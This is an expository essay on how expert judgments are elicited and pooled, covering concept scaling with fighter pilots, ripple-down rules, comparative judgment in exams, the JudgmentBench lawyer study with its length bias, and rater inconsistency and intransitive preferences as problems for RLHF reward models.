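Multidimensional scaling places the concepts as points in a space so that the distances between them match the ratings as closely as possible. The other algorithm draws a network, linking two concepts directly unless a chain of closer relationships already connects them. In *Network Structures in Proximity Data*, Schvaneveldt, Durso and Dearholt (1989) give an example in which psychology students rated 25 concepts from nature. On a scale where 0 is closest, the average distance was 1.8 between chicken and bird, 1.5 between chicken and feathers, and 0.8 between feathers and bird. One version of the algorithm measures a chain by its longest link, so the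 chain from chicken through feathers to bird has a length of 1.5. Because this is shorter than the direct distance of 1.8, the network omits the link between chicken and bird. Robin keeps its direct link to bird because that distance is only 1.2, while the chain through feathers measures 1.7. The network therefore distinguishes a typical bird from a less typical one, although nobody asked for that distinction.

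To test the pilots' structures, the Air Force team left out one pilot from each of two groups, used the rest to find a boundary between the groups, and checked which side each omitted pilot fell on. They repeated this for every possible pair, a test in which guessing would be right half the time.

| Basis for the classification | Trainees or experienced pilots | Instructors or Guard pilots |
|---|---|---|
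| Raw ratings | 85% | 59% |
| Network links | 93% | 69% |
| Distances from multidimensional scaling | 97% | 85% |

Quick, unexplained judgments therefore contained a good deal of information about a pilot's experience, and the algorithms revealed more of it than the raw numbers did. As with Goldberg's models of clinicians, the fitting presumably removed some inconsistency from the judgments. The figures for the two experienced groups are less reliable than they look, because they come from 126 classifications of only 16 people.

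The high scores in the first column may only show that the method picked out people who didn't know the vocabulary. The trainees had not had any fighter training, and they reported very little or no familiarity with several of the terms. The researchers could partly check this explanation because they had sorted the concepts by how well the trainees' links matched the experts'. Using only the eight concepts that the trainees understood best, most of them familiar ones such as airspeed and overtake, the researchers classified 82 percent of the pilots correctly. Using the ten concepts that the trainees understood worst, they classified all the pilots correctly. So unfamiliar words probably account for some of the method's success but not all of it.

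The ratings also exposed gaps that the trainees did not report. Nearly all of the trainees said they had used the concept of acceleration in flying, but their network did not link it to extension, while the networks of both groups of experienced pilots did.

The experienced pilots' structures were also simpler. The instructors' network for air-to-air combat had 40 links, compared with 51 in the trainees' network. For concepts about firing at a ground target, the instructors' network had 37 links and the trainees' had 65. The researchers concluded that experts pick out the critical relationships. Experience may also make people's ratings more coherent. In a later study, *Knowledge Acquisition in Distributed Mission Training*, pilots rated 21 concepts from air-to-air combat, and those with more fighter experience gave more consistent ratings before the training began.

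These results were still well short of an expert system. The structures could tell experienced pilots from trainees, but nobody in the 1984 study used them to choose a manoeuvre. The instructors' network placed guns and snapshot closer together than any other linked pair, yet it contained no rule about when to fire.

The procedure also relied on words before and after the ratings. Somebody first had to choose the 30 concepts, and senior instructor pilots helped, according to an earlier report on the project, *Conceptual Structures in Fighter Pilots* (Schvaneveldt, Anderson and colleagues, 1983). If they had left out an important concept, perhaps because it has no name, the ratings could not have revealed it. Somebody then had to interpret the results. A network shows that bird has links to both robin and feathers, but a person has to add that a robin *is* a bird and that a bird *has* feathers.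 The researchers later worked out what relationships the links in the instructors' network stood for, and Cooke and McDonald devoted a separate study to labelling links.

The researchers also had to name the dimensions that multidimensional scaling produced. With help from Air Force personnel, they interpreted all three dimensions of the air-to-air space. One was the order in which things come up in an encounter, another contrasted lead pursuit with lag pursuit, and the third seemed to separate distance from relative position. For the attack on a ground target, they could name only one of the three dimensions. Yet the instructors' ratings depended on the two unnamed dimensions much more than the trainees' did, with average weights of 0.33 and 0.30 for instructors and 0.18 and 0.17 for trainees.

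These unnamed dimensions are probably the closest anyone in this work came to capturing expert knowledge that nobody could put into words, but the evidence is weak. The researchers built the space from the instructors' ratings, so any group that rated differently would have fitted it less well, whether or not the dimensions meant anything. Experts also can't check a dimension that has no name, and engineers can't put it into a rule.

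The algorithms also make assumptions about the judgments, as the Bradley–Terry model does. Distances in space have to obey certain laws. For instance, if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be very far from C. People's ratings break these laws, and the Air Force team treated the violations as noise. Treating them this way sometimes distorts what raters plainly meant. In the study of natural concepts, students rated chicken as very close to feathers but not to bat, yet multidimensional scaling placed chicken far from feathers and near bat. The network algorithm avoided that mistake but gave no overall dimensions.

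### Ripple-down rules

A third approach asked the expert for very few words, and only after something had gone wrong. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) traces it to the frustration of the engineers and pathologists who maintained Garvan ES1, one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use. Garvan ES1 added clinical comments to biochemistry reports for general practitioners, and it needed continuous maintenance from 1984 until at least 1989. In a conventional system, any change to a rule may disrupt other conclusions, so changes take longer as the system grows.

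With ripple-down rules, the expert reviews the program's conclusions on cases as they arise in ordinary work. When a conclusion is wrong, the expert gives the right one and picks a feature that separates the new case from the stored case that prompted the faulty rule. The program adds the correction as an exception to the old rule, which stays unchanged, and stores the new case with the exception.

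Richards illustrates this with animals. The first one croaks and reproduces in water. The expert calls it a frog because it croaks, so the program's first rule is that anything that croaks is a frog. The second animal growls, has black spots and suckles its young. The expert calls it a leopard because of the spots, so the program will test for spots whenever an animal doesn't croak. The next animal croaks, has black spots and short back legs, and reproduces in water. The program classifies it as a frog because it croaks, but the expert recognizes it as a toad.

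The expert now has to say how this toad differs from the stored frog. Both croak and reproduce in water, so the remaining differences are the toad's short back legs and black spots. Suppose the expert picks the legs. The program adds an exception to the frog rule: if the animal croaks and has short back legs, it is a toad. The stored frog is still classified as a frog, because its record doesn't list short back legs. If a black animal with black spots turns up later, the program will classify it as a leopard, and the expert can add an exception that makes it a panther because of its colour. An animal is then classified as a panther if it does not croak, has black spots and is black. The expert only had to supply the colour, because the other two conditions came from earlier rules.

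A rule based on black spots would also have separated the toad from the frog and classified all the animals so far correctly, but it would have labeled the next frog with spots and long back legs a toad. The verdict "toad" fits a rule about legs and a rule about spots equally well, and the expert settles which one to use by naming the feature. A rater who only clicks on the better of two answers gives the reward model no information about which feature mattered.

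Experts don't always pick well the first time. In the animal example, the leopard rule is too general, since many other things have black spots. Richards reports that in tests of a later version that allowed several conclusions per case, experts usually had a precise enough rule after two or three cases. Early programs also listed the differences between the new case and the stored one, so the expert only had to recognise the important difference. With more complicated cases the list became too long to review, and many later systems dropped it.

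PEIRS, a system for interpreting chemical pathology reports, was the first program built this way to go into routine use, around 1990. Richards reports that by 2009, 14 pathology laboratories had used a later commercial system, Labwizard, to build about 100 knowledge bases, and it had processed about 30 million patient reports. Adding a rule took an expert about a minute on average, even in a knowledge base with thousands of rules. At that rate, a thousand rules would take about 17 hours, far less than the interviews for PUFF's 55 rules had taken. The comparison isn't quite fair, because many ripple-down rules are small corrections.

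Laboratories kept adding rules to the system, so it very likely helped them. But Richards is one of the method's researchers, and routine use does not show how the method would compare with an alternative on the same cases. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, a sceptical review, called for an experiment to test whether ripple-down rules and similar tools are as effective as their supporters believe.

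Pathology also suits the method unusually well because its cases arrive as lists of named measurements. The expert can pick a feature only if the record contains it. Richards says an engineer will probably help decide on the attributes and the structure of the cases at the start, after which the experts can work largely on their own. Bloomfield's objection about attributes therefore still applies, although the expert no longer has to say how all the attributes combine.

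In 1997, Shiraz and Sammut used the method on a skill that is much harder to describe, flying an aircraft in a simulator. Richards calls much of the knowledge involved subconscious or tacit, and says interviews cannot capture it. The operator reviewed cases and corrected separate sets of rules for the elevator, flaps, roll and throttle. But the researchers also had a learning program derive rules from the flight log, so some of the skill was captured from what the operator did rather than from reasons the operator gave.

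### Reasons made for the occasion

Paul Compton and R. Jansen, who introduced ripple-down rules, had a more radical explanation of the articulation problem, based on how experts behaved at the Garvan Institute, where Garvan ES1 was in use. An expert would look at a case and make a recommendation, and mention features of the case to account for it only when asked. As Richards summarises their view, experts "never explain how they reach a conclusion" but justify it, making up the justification to fit the context in which someone has questioned it.

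An expert who is asked why a toad isn't a frog mentions its short back legs, but if asked why it isn't a leopard, would more likely mention that it croaks. Both are good reasons, but neither defines a toad, and the expert may not have used either to recognise it. If all expert reasons are like this, an engineer who asks for the general rule is asking for something the expert never had. Feigenbaum had thought that experts already had the rules and that patient work would uncover them, whereas Compton and Jansen thought that the work produced the rules.

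Their thesis is a good argument for comparison. If people find reasons by contrasting a case with some alternative, then an engineer should supply the alternative, and both the repertory grid and ripple-down rules do that. It is also an argument for caring more about experts' verdicts than about their explanations. (A rater who is asked to give reasons for a preference may likewise be defending a choice already made.)

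But the thesis also makes it harder to believe that one fixed standard lies behind all of an expert's choices. Suppose a rater picks the more accurate answer when two answers differ a lot in accuracy, and the clearer one otherwise. Answer A has an accuracy of 3 and a clarity of 1, B has 2 and 2, and C has 1 and 3. The rater prefers B to A and C to B, because in both pairs the accuracy is similar and the second answer is clearer. But the rater prefers A to C, because the gap in accuracy is large. The rater has followed the rule without error, but the choices form a circle, which the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent.

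Kelly had expected something like this. He said, in passages that Gaines and Shaw quote, that the relationships between a person's distinctions change with the incidents the person applies them to.

It is unclear how far the thesis can be relied on, since it rests largely on observing experts in one kind of medical work. It also concerns their reasons, not their verdicts. An expert might call the same animal a toad every time but give a different reason each time. Ripple-down rules depend on consistent verdicts, because the program checks each correction against stored cases and their conclusions. If pathologists often changed their minds about old cases, these checks would preserve mistakes. The method's success in pathology therefore suggests that verdicts there are fairly stable, even if the reasons vary.

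### Alike is not the same as better

Comparing cases clearly helped experts say more than they could in answer to a general question, but it did not remove the need for their words. Scaling needed the fewest words from the expert, but it produced a map of concepts that could identify experienced pilots and could not make a pilot's decisions. The repertory grid and ripple-down rules could produce working rules, but the expert had to name the features. None of these methods learned to judge new cases from choices that nobody had explained, which is how a reward model is supposed to combine their advantages.

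The knowledge engineers also asked a different question from the one RLHF raters answer. Pilots rated how closely two concepts were related, and the order of the concepts doesn't matter in such a rating: guns are as close to airspeed as airspeed is to guns. A rater who prefers one essay to another is ranking them. That ranking can't be inferred from how similar the essays are, because one of two very similar essays can be clearly better, and two with almost nothing in common can be equally good.

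Even perfect judgments of similarity would not settle which item is better. If three drafts are at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line, the distances between them are 1, 2 and 3. Reversing the line puts the drafts at 3, 2 and 0. This moves the first draft to the other end of the ranking but leaves the distances unchanged, so someone still has to say which end is better. The pilot study is therefore evidence that quick judgments without reasons can reflect expertise, but not that choices between a better and a worse answer do.

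## Do comparisons capture expert judgments of quality better than written criteria?

In a direct test, the same group of experts judges the same kind of work both by comparing examples and by applying written criteria. The test also needs an independent indication of which work is better. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 51 lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. The lawyers' comparisons matched the intended quality order of the answers far better than their rubric scores did, but a follow-up linked about two thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance to answer length.

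### Lawyers judging by both methods

The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. They included revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour and drafting questions for a first client interview. Eleven of the lawyers worked at two large US firms and took part through the firms' pro bono programmes. A data company, Snorkel AI, recruited and paid the other 40. The lawyers reported between 3 and 35 years of experience, with a median of 10.

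An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the answers at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). Its prompt defined six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance) and set all six to the same level. A lawyer with more than 30 years in transactional law reviewed several ways to vary the answers' quality and thought this one was realistic. As a further check, GPT-5.4 preferred excellent answers to good ones in 69% of comparisons, and good answers to intermediate ones in 67%.

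For each task they took on, lawyers saw one answer at each level and either scored all three against a rubric or compared all three pairs, with no ties allowed. The method alternated from one task to the next, so no lawyer used both on the same task. Each task had its own expert-written rubric of 2 to 26 criteria. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
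|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |

To make the two methods comparable, the first row counts a pair as right if the lawyer gave the higher-level answer the higher rubric score, and as half right if the scores were equal. Guessing would score 50 percent.

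### How modest judgments add up to a near-perfect order

Single comparisons were right only about two times in three, but the pooled order was nearly perfect. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9 percent chance of picking the higher-level answer, a majority will pick it about 93 percent of the time. That falls to 64 percent if each lawyer's chance is 54.2 percent.

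Yang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons and averaged the rubric scores instead of counting votes, but the results were close to those expected from counting votes. The pooled comparisons ranked the higher level first in 91 percent of cases, and the averaged rubric scores did so in 57 percent.

With three levels, the rank correlation for a task is 1 if the order is as intended, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. An average of 0.908 is therefore equivalent to roughly one swap of neighbours in every five tasks. Random orders would average 0, so the 0.150 for rubric scores is only a little better than chance.

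Pooling works this well only if raters favor the better answer on average and make their mistakes independently. If lawyers had no view about quality but slightly preferred answers with more headings, a large enough group would rank answers almost perfectly by number of headings.

The pooled order also ranks levels rather than individual answers. Claude had written 50 versions of each answer at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same version. The 0.908 means that the group could tell which prompt tended to produce the better answers. As Yang and colleagues point out, 66.9 percent is the figure to use when deciding how far to trust one lawyer's choice between two particular answers.

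### Making the lower-level answer longer

In the original comparisons, the higher-level answer was the longer one 99.3 percent of the time, so always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did. Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers kept the excellent answer in each pair and had the model rewrite the intermediate one to reverse the difference in length. If the excellent answer had 1,400 words and the intermediate one 700, the new intermediate answer would have about 2,100. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs, all of which they had seen in their original form. They had preferred the excellent answer 70.3 percent of the time. With the lengths reversed, they preferred it 43.7 percent of the time, so they now chose the answer meant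 to be worse more often than not.

Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q, both in percentage points:

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Subtracting one equation from the other gives L = 13.3, and adding them gives Q = 7.0. The original advantage over chance was 20.3 points, so length accounts for about 66 percent of it. The model implies that lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57 percent of the time if the two answers were equally long.

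This calculation assumes that length has an equal effect in both directions and that rewriting an answer changes only its length. The second assumption is doubtful. A longer answer may contain more useful analysis, in which case some of the 13.3 points reflect a real improvement that the lawyers were right to respond to. But if the model padded the answer to reach the target and made it worse, the true effect of length is larger than 13.3 points. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 57 percent for the share unrelated to length.

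The lawyers did not seem to respond to how much the answers differed in length. In the original data, they matched the intended order 64.0 percent of the time when the word counts were closest and 65.7 percent when they were furthest apart. Perhaps they noticed which answer was longer but paid little attention to how much longer it was.

Length explains much of why the comparisons beat chance, but nobody knows how much of their lead over the rubrics it explains. The corrected 57 percent for comparisons can't be fairly set against the 54.2 percent for rubrics, because Yang and colleagues report no matching test for rubric scores. Those scores may depend on length too, since a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion. The 57 percent also comes from 12 lawyers and leaves out the pairs of good and intermediate answers.

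### Why the rubric scores did so badly

Yang and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap, and say that they cannot fully distinguish between them with their design. People may find it easier to tell two things apart than to rate one on its own. Or legal work may have qualities, such as persuasive force and strategic judgment, that experienced lawyers recognise but cannot easily list in advance. If this second explanation, the articulation problem, were the main cause, JudgmentBench would be strong evidence that comparisons overcome it.

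Comparing helped the most experienced lawyers less than it helped some junior ones, which suggests that tacit knowledge is not the main cause, since the most experienced lawyers have the most of it. Lawyers with 4 to 7 years of experience matched the intended order in 74 percent of their comparisons, 19 percentage points better than with rubrics. Lawyers with 20 years or more matched it in only 56 percent, 5 points better than with rubrics. This evidence is weak because the most senior group had only seven lawyers. Senior lawyers may also have disagreed with the prompt about what makes an answer excellent, perhaps because they like a shorter memo, and the test would count that disagreement as error.

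The test also had a limited ability to detect tacit quality in the first place. The researchers created the differences between the answers by writing down six qualities and defining each in a sentence. Whatever the lawyers recognised, somebody had already put at least a rough version of it into words. (Naming "nuance" in a prompt is still much easier than writing a rule for scoring it.)

Yang and colleagues gave the same two tasks to eight AI models, and every one also did better with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order in 89 percent of its comparisons but only 47 percent of the time with rubrics. Because the models have never practiced law, their advantage from comparing cannot come from years of legal practice.

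There is more direct evidence that the rubrics themselves were poorly suited to this job. On individual criteria, a higher-level and a lower-level answer received the same points about three quarters of the time. Excellent answers scored higher than good ones on 13.3 percent of criteria and lower on 11.1 percent. The rubric for one task, finding the right form for a proxy statement, had only two criteria, which can hardly separate three competent answers. In a sample of five rubrics, 80 percent of the items corresponded to one of the six qualities, but mostly to completeness.

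Deductions were a further problem, at least in GPT-5.4's scores. Its average positive points rose with quality, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but so did its average deductions, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, which left the excellent answers with the lowest total. Perhaps the longer answers contained more mistakes, in which case the deductions reflected real flaws that the intended order did not account for. Leaving out the deductions made little difference for the lawyers' own scores.

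None of this rules out qualities that experts recognize but cannot describe, since a rubric may be weak precisely because its writers could not say what they value. But a low score for these rubrics doesn't show that written criteria in general work poorly. JudgmentBench also changed two things at once, since the lawyers who compared answers had no rubric, while those who used a rubric made no comparisons. Any benefit could therefore come from comparing, from dropping the criteria, or from both.

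### Comparing with the criteria still in view

A study of Chinese painting comes closer to separating them. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, recruited 15 specialists from fine-arts academies, five each for flower-and-bird, landscape and figure painting. Each specialist judged 50 paintings on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, first scoring them from 1 to 5 and then, after a two-day rest, comparing them in pairs. They had a written rubric beside them both times. The top level for coloration in flower-and-bird painting, for example, mentioned the clarity of one master and the boldness of another.

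The specialists agreed with each other more when they made comparisons than when they gave scores. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 to 1, averaged 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with scores. The advantage was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for coloration, as we would expect if comparisons help most with qualities that are hard to define.

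But the comparisons supplied far more data. Each specialist gave a painting one score for each quality, but compared it with about 24 others. The comparisons took about 108 of the 115 hours the specialists spent on the project. Some of the higher agreement could therefore come from averaging out mistakes. Zhao and colleagues tested this by turning the scores into choices, so that a painting with a 4 beat a painting with a 3, and measuring agreement on individual pairs. All five specialists agreed on 42 percent of the real comparisons and 29 percent of the converted ones. Agreement corrected for chance was also higher for the real comparisons, at 0.373 against 0.306, so the extra data does not explain the whole difference. However, the specialists knew the paintings better by the time they compared them, which may also have raised agreement.

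Both formats included the rubric, so this result favours comparing over scoring but doesn't support dropping written criteria. It also measures agreement, and specialists trained in the same tradition can agree because they share a taste.

*Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI model with a good rubric graded law exams no better by comparing answers in pairs than by scoring them one at a time. The study checked the model's grades against the professors' own, using students' answers from four subjects at leading US law schools. There were 205 answers and the model was GPT-5, according to *GradeLegal* (2026), a study of automated grading for German law exams. *SoK* (Nagl, October 2026), a survey of ways to grade legal answers, reports that the correlations with the professors' grades were between 0.66 and 0.80 without a rubric, and between 0.78 and 0.93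 with the professor's rubric.

The standard used here favours rubrics, since the professors presumably had the same criteria in mind when they graded. In JudgmentBench, the standard was a prompt that the rubric writers had never seen. Each method does well when the standard resembles it, and neither study has a measure of legal quality that is independent of both methods.

Nagl calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics, but only for ranking answers. He objects that all six qualities rose or fell together in JudgmentBench, whereas real answers differ in which issues they address, and a rubric records those differences. Yang and colleagues tried to meet this objection by generating answers that were strong on some qualities and weak on others. GPT-5.4 still did better with comparisons than with rubrics, by 58 percent to 45, but no lawyers judged these answers.

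Written criteria can help human graders as well. In a German mock exam that Nagl includes in the survey, graders' marks for the same script spread over 5.25 points without a marking scheme and 2.94 points with one. But criteria can miss what matters most to an expert. In a Polish study, an AI grader received an examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave three AI-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points. Either the criteria did not specify how much such errors should count, or the AI grader failed to spot them.

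### Dropping the mark scheme

Educational researchers have argued about this for longer than AI developers have. In a method they call comparative judgment, examiners compare pupils' work in pairs, judging each piece as a whole, and a statistical model combines their choices into a ranking. *Comparative Judgement*, an explainer from the English exam board AQA, traces the method to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published his law of comparative judgment in 1927. Thurstone assumed that a person's impression of an item varies around an average from one occasion to the next. If two items have similar averages, the weaker one will sometimes make the better impression and win, so how often it wins can be used to estimate how far apart the averages are. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same idea with a slightly different formula.

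In 2004 Alastair Pollitt was the first to suggest comparative judgment as an alternative to marking exams, according to *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012). He argued that a judgment of a whole performance is sometimes better than the sum of many "micro-judgements" about individual questions. Whitehouse and Pollitt recommend the method especially for work whose merits are difficult to describe in a mark scheme. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes a version that researchers at Goldsmiths in London developed between 2004 and 2010 to let judges tell better work from worse without allocating numbers.

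A mark scheme can also limit what an exam tests. In a 2015 study, Ian Jones and Matthew Inglis had examiners write a school mathematics paper without having to produce a mark scheme. The examiners wrote less structured questions with more problem-solving than usual. Experts then assessed the pupils' answers by comparing them with one another, and Jones and Inglis judged the results reliable and valid. If examiners can set only questions with markable answers, some of the mathematics that teachers care about never gets tested. This is probably the best argument for comparisons in education, and it holds even if comparisons are no more accurate than marks.

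The usual evidence for comparative judgment is its reliability, meaning how consistently judges separate stronger work from weaker. *Beyond reliability* (Egelandsdal and Færstad, 2026) cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Verhavert and colleagues, which found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work and 0.90 takes roughly 25 to 37. Since each comparison involves two pieces of work, a hundred essays would need about 600 comparisons to reach 0.70 and about 1,500 to reach 0.90.

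Comparing can take longer than scoring overall, even if each comparison is quick. Egelandsdal and Færstad cite a study in which five science teachers needed 14 hours to compare 154 short answers and 3 hours to mark them. JudgmentBench found comparisons faster because it had only three levels to order, which takes three comparisons or three rubric scores. With more items to rank, each item needs more comparisons but still only one score.

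The high reliability may also come less from comparing essays than from pooling judges' opinions. Benton and Gallacher raise this possibility in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, because comparative judgment statistically combines many opinions on each essay, whereas an ordinary mark is one examiner's opinion. Pooling makes ordinary grades more reliable too. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96, which is as high as comparative judgment usually gets. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, tried marking, ranking and paired comparison in its *Marking reliability studies 2017*, no method was clearly the best at producing a reliable order.

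Kinnear, Jones and Davies distinguish two common estimates of reliability in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*. Scale separation reliability is calculated from a single pool of judgments, while split-halves reliability measures how closely the rankings from two separate groups of judges agree. Critics have pointed out that scale separation reliability can be too high when software pairs scripts based on earlier results.

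### What the examiners agreed about

Even a perfectly reliable ranking may measure the wrong thing. Whitehouse, in *Testing the validity of judgements about geography essays*, observed that several reports had found highly reliable rankings, but none had examined whether the judges' criteria were valid. Judges have criteria even if nobody has written them down. Leech and Chambers (2022), in *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, asked what a judge's internalised sense of quality consists of in practice.

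Egelandsdal and Færstad studied this question using 107 exam papers from two third-year law courses in Norway, tax law and climate law. Examiners had already graded the papers in the ordinary way. Nine experienced examiners then made 90 comparisons each. They could consult guides to the expected answers but did not have to follow them. Reliability was high, at 0.85 for tax law and 0.89 for climate law. More than 90 percent of papers in each course came within one grade of their original mark, though fewer than half received exactly the same grade.

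Turning the order into grades took extra work because the course coordinators had to reread papers near each possible boundary. In tax law, this took nearly ten hours.

Comparisons moved six papers by two grades or more, and two reviewers graded each of them again without seeing either earlier grade. For five papers, their grades were closer to the original grade than to the comparison grade, and for the sixth they fell about halfway between. Comparisons had raised one tax paper from a C to an A. The reviewers found its structure very clear, almost schematic, but its legal reasoning superficial, and gave it a C and a D. They used conventional grading, so they may have shared some of its biases. Even so, most examiners would presumably want to know that reviewers who read an A paper closely gave it a C and a D.

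Smaller discrepancies followed the same pattern. One of the reviewers looked at the papers that differed by one grade and found that 16 of the 26 that did better under comparison had an easily followed structure, while 17 of the 25 that did worse were hard to read. Several examiners admitted afterwards that presentation had influenced them more than they intended. So the examiners agreed with one another, with a reliability of 0.89, partly because they were all responding to clear writing, a surface feature that is much easier to see at a glance than sound legal reasoning.

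Haste is probably one reason why readable papers did so well. Four of the five climate-law examiners had a median time of about 90 seconds or less per comparison, and two of them took around 20 seconds, which is too little time to read two papers of 1,000 to 3,000 words each. The tax-law examiners had to write a short reason for every choice, and their median times ranged from 2 to 22 minutes. Even so, four of the six large discrepancies were in tax law, and its grades matched the originals less often, so haste cannot be the only reason. This does not show that writing reasons is useless, because the tax papers were longer and the two courses differed in other ways.

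## Do raters agree with themselves and with one another?

Agreement doesn't prove that a judgment is sound, as the Norwegian law exams showed, but disagreement is a problem for a reward model too, because the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that a single set of scores lies behind all the choices. That assumption can fail in three ways:

- A rater contradicts an earlier choice, picking A over B on Monday and B over A on Thursday.
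- A rater's choices form a cycle: A over B, B over C, and C over A.
- Raters hold different standards, so that one always picks A and another always picks B.

In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert points out that developers rely on a 1947 theorem from economics to justify giving each answer one score. The theorem requires, among other conditions, that people can rank any two options and that their preferences never form a cycle. Lambert thinks the preferences in RLHF meet essentially none of these conditions.

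### Asking the same question twice

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that people's judgment should count as expert only if they agree with themselves and with other experts, and he used pathologists as his example. When pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsies twice, their two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.61, according to an article by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues that Low (2018) reposted. Collins gives 0.63. Both figures probably come from Einhorn's study.

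If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.61 means that a pathologist would put two randomly chosen biopsies in the same order on both occasions about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Comparing the two biopsies side by side might be more reliable, since it doesn't require the pathologist to use the scale consistently.

People may also contradict themselves because they had no opinion to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF researchers should find out whether a response reflects a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. *Position* draws on decades of survey research to distinguish several cases.

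Some people have no opinion but answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Other people form an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out, and may form a different one next time. A settled preference stays much the same over time, even when someone rewords the question, and it predicts what the person does.

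Comparisons can capture a preference that a rater can't explain, but only if that preference is settled. A click from a rater with no opinion looks the same as any other, and the interface can make this worse. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, so they had to lean one way or the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI answers out of 100. They found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for the same answer to the same prompt, from the same AI model, differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 of these to having no opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to mistakes such as not reading the answer, and only one to a real preference, which was not fully formed.

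One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers saw no basis for a preference in such a simple greeting. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They thought this rater had formed an opinion on the spot, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

The 25 cases are 57 percent of the large contradictions, not of all ratings. The researchers also sorted the cases mostly by what the prompt was about, without asking the raters. The person who scored the greeting may not have known whether a correct but trivial reply deserves 100 or 10. A comparison would avoid that confusion about the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, probably reflect stable preferences.

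Developers could check for contradictions fairly cheaply by showing raters some pairs twice, with at least 20 others in between. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of a $5,000 job would cost another $250. They chose their datasets because the more widely used ones rarely include such repeats.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts and moves average ratings by more than 13 points. Both results come from ratings, as in PRISM, rather than pairwise comparisons.

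The paper's appendix supports a smaller effect. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the dividing line between harmless and harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11 percent), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6 percent probably comes from adding these to get 28 prompts, although nobody would apply both filters at once.

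The more consistent half's average rating was 13 points higher than the less consistent half's, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

Another problem is that PluriHarms measured consistency only indirectly. Its raters saw each prompt only once, so it couldn't check whether they would give the same answer again. Instead, it grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied in random sets of that rater's scores, dividing the first by the second. Raters whose scores varied less within themes than at random counted as more consistent.

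But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so scores within a theme should vary. One of their prompts asks which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. A rater who gives 95 to every prompt that mentions self-harm would look more consistent than one who gives this question 20 and a request for instructions 95. The raters who seemed inconsistent may have given lower scores because they made finer distinctions.

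A separate test of rewording gives better evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. Most scores were therefore fairly steady, but a substantial minority depended on the wording.

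### Choices that go round in a circle

Amos Tversky found real people whose preferences went in a circle, much like those of the invented rater who compared accuracy and clarity. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he offered them five gambles. Gamble A offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each of the next four gambles raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so gamble E offered an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Participants saw the chances as shaded sectors of a circle, without numbers.

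The sectors looked almost the same for neighbouring gambles, so people tended to choose the bigger prize: A over B, B over C, and so on. The difference in chances was obvious between A and E, and people tended to choose E. Tversky gave eight students every pair 20 times over five sessions, and most of them showed this pattern. He had picked them from 18 because they seemed prone to it in a preliminary session, so the experiment shows that stable cycles can happen but not how common they are.

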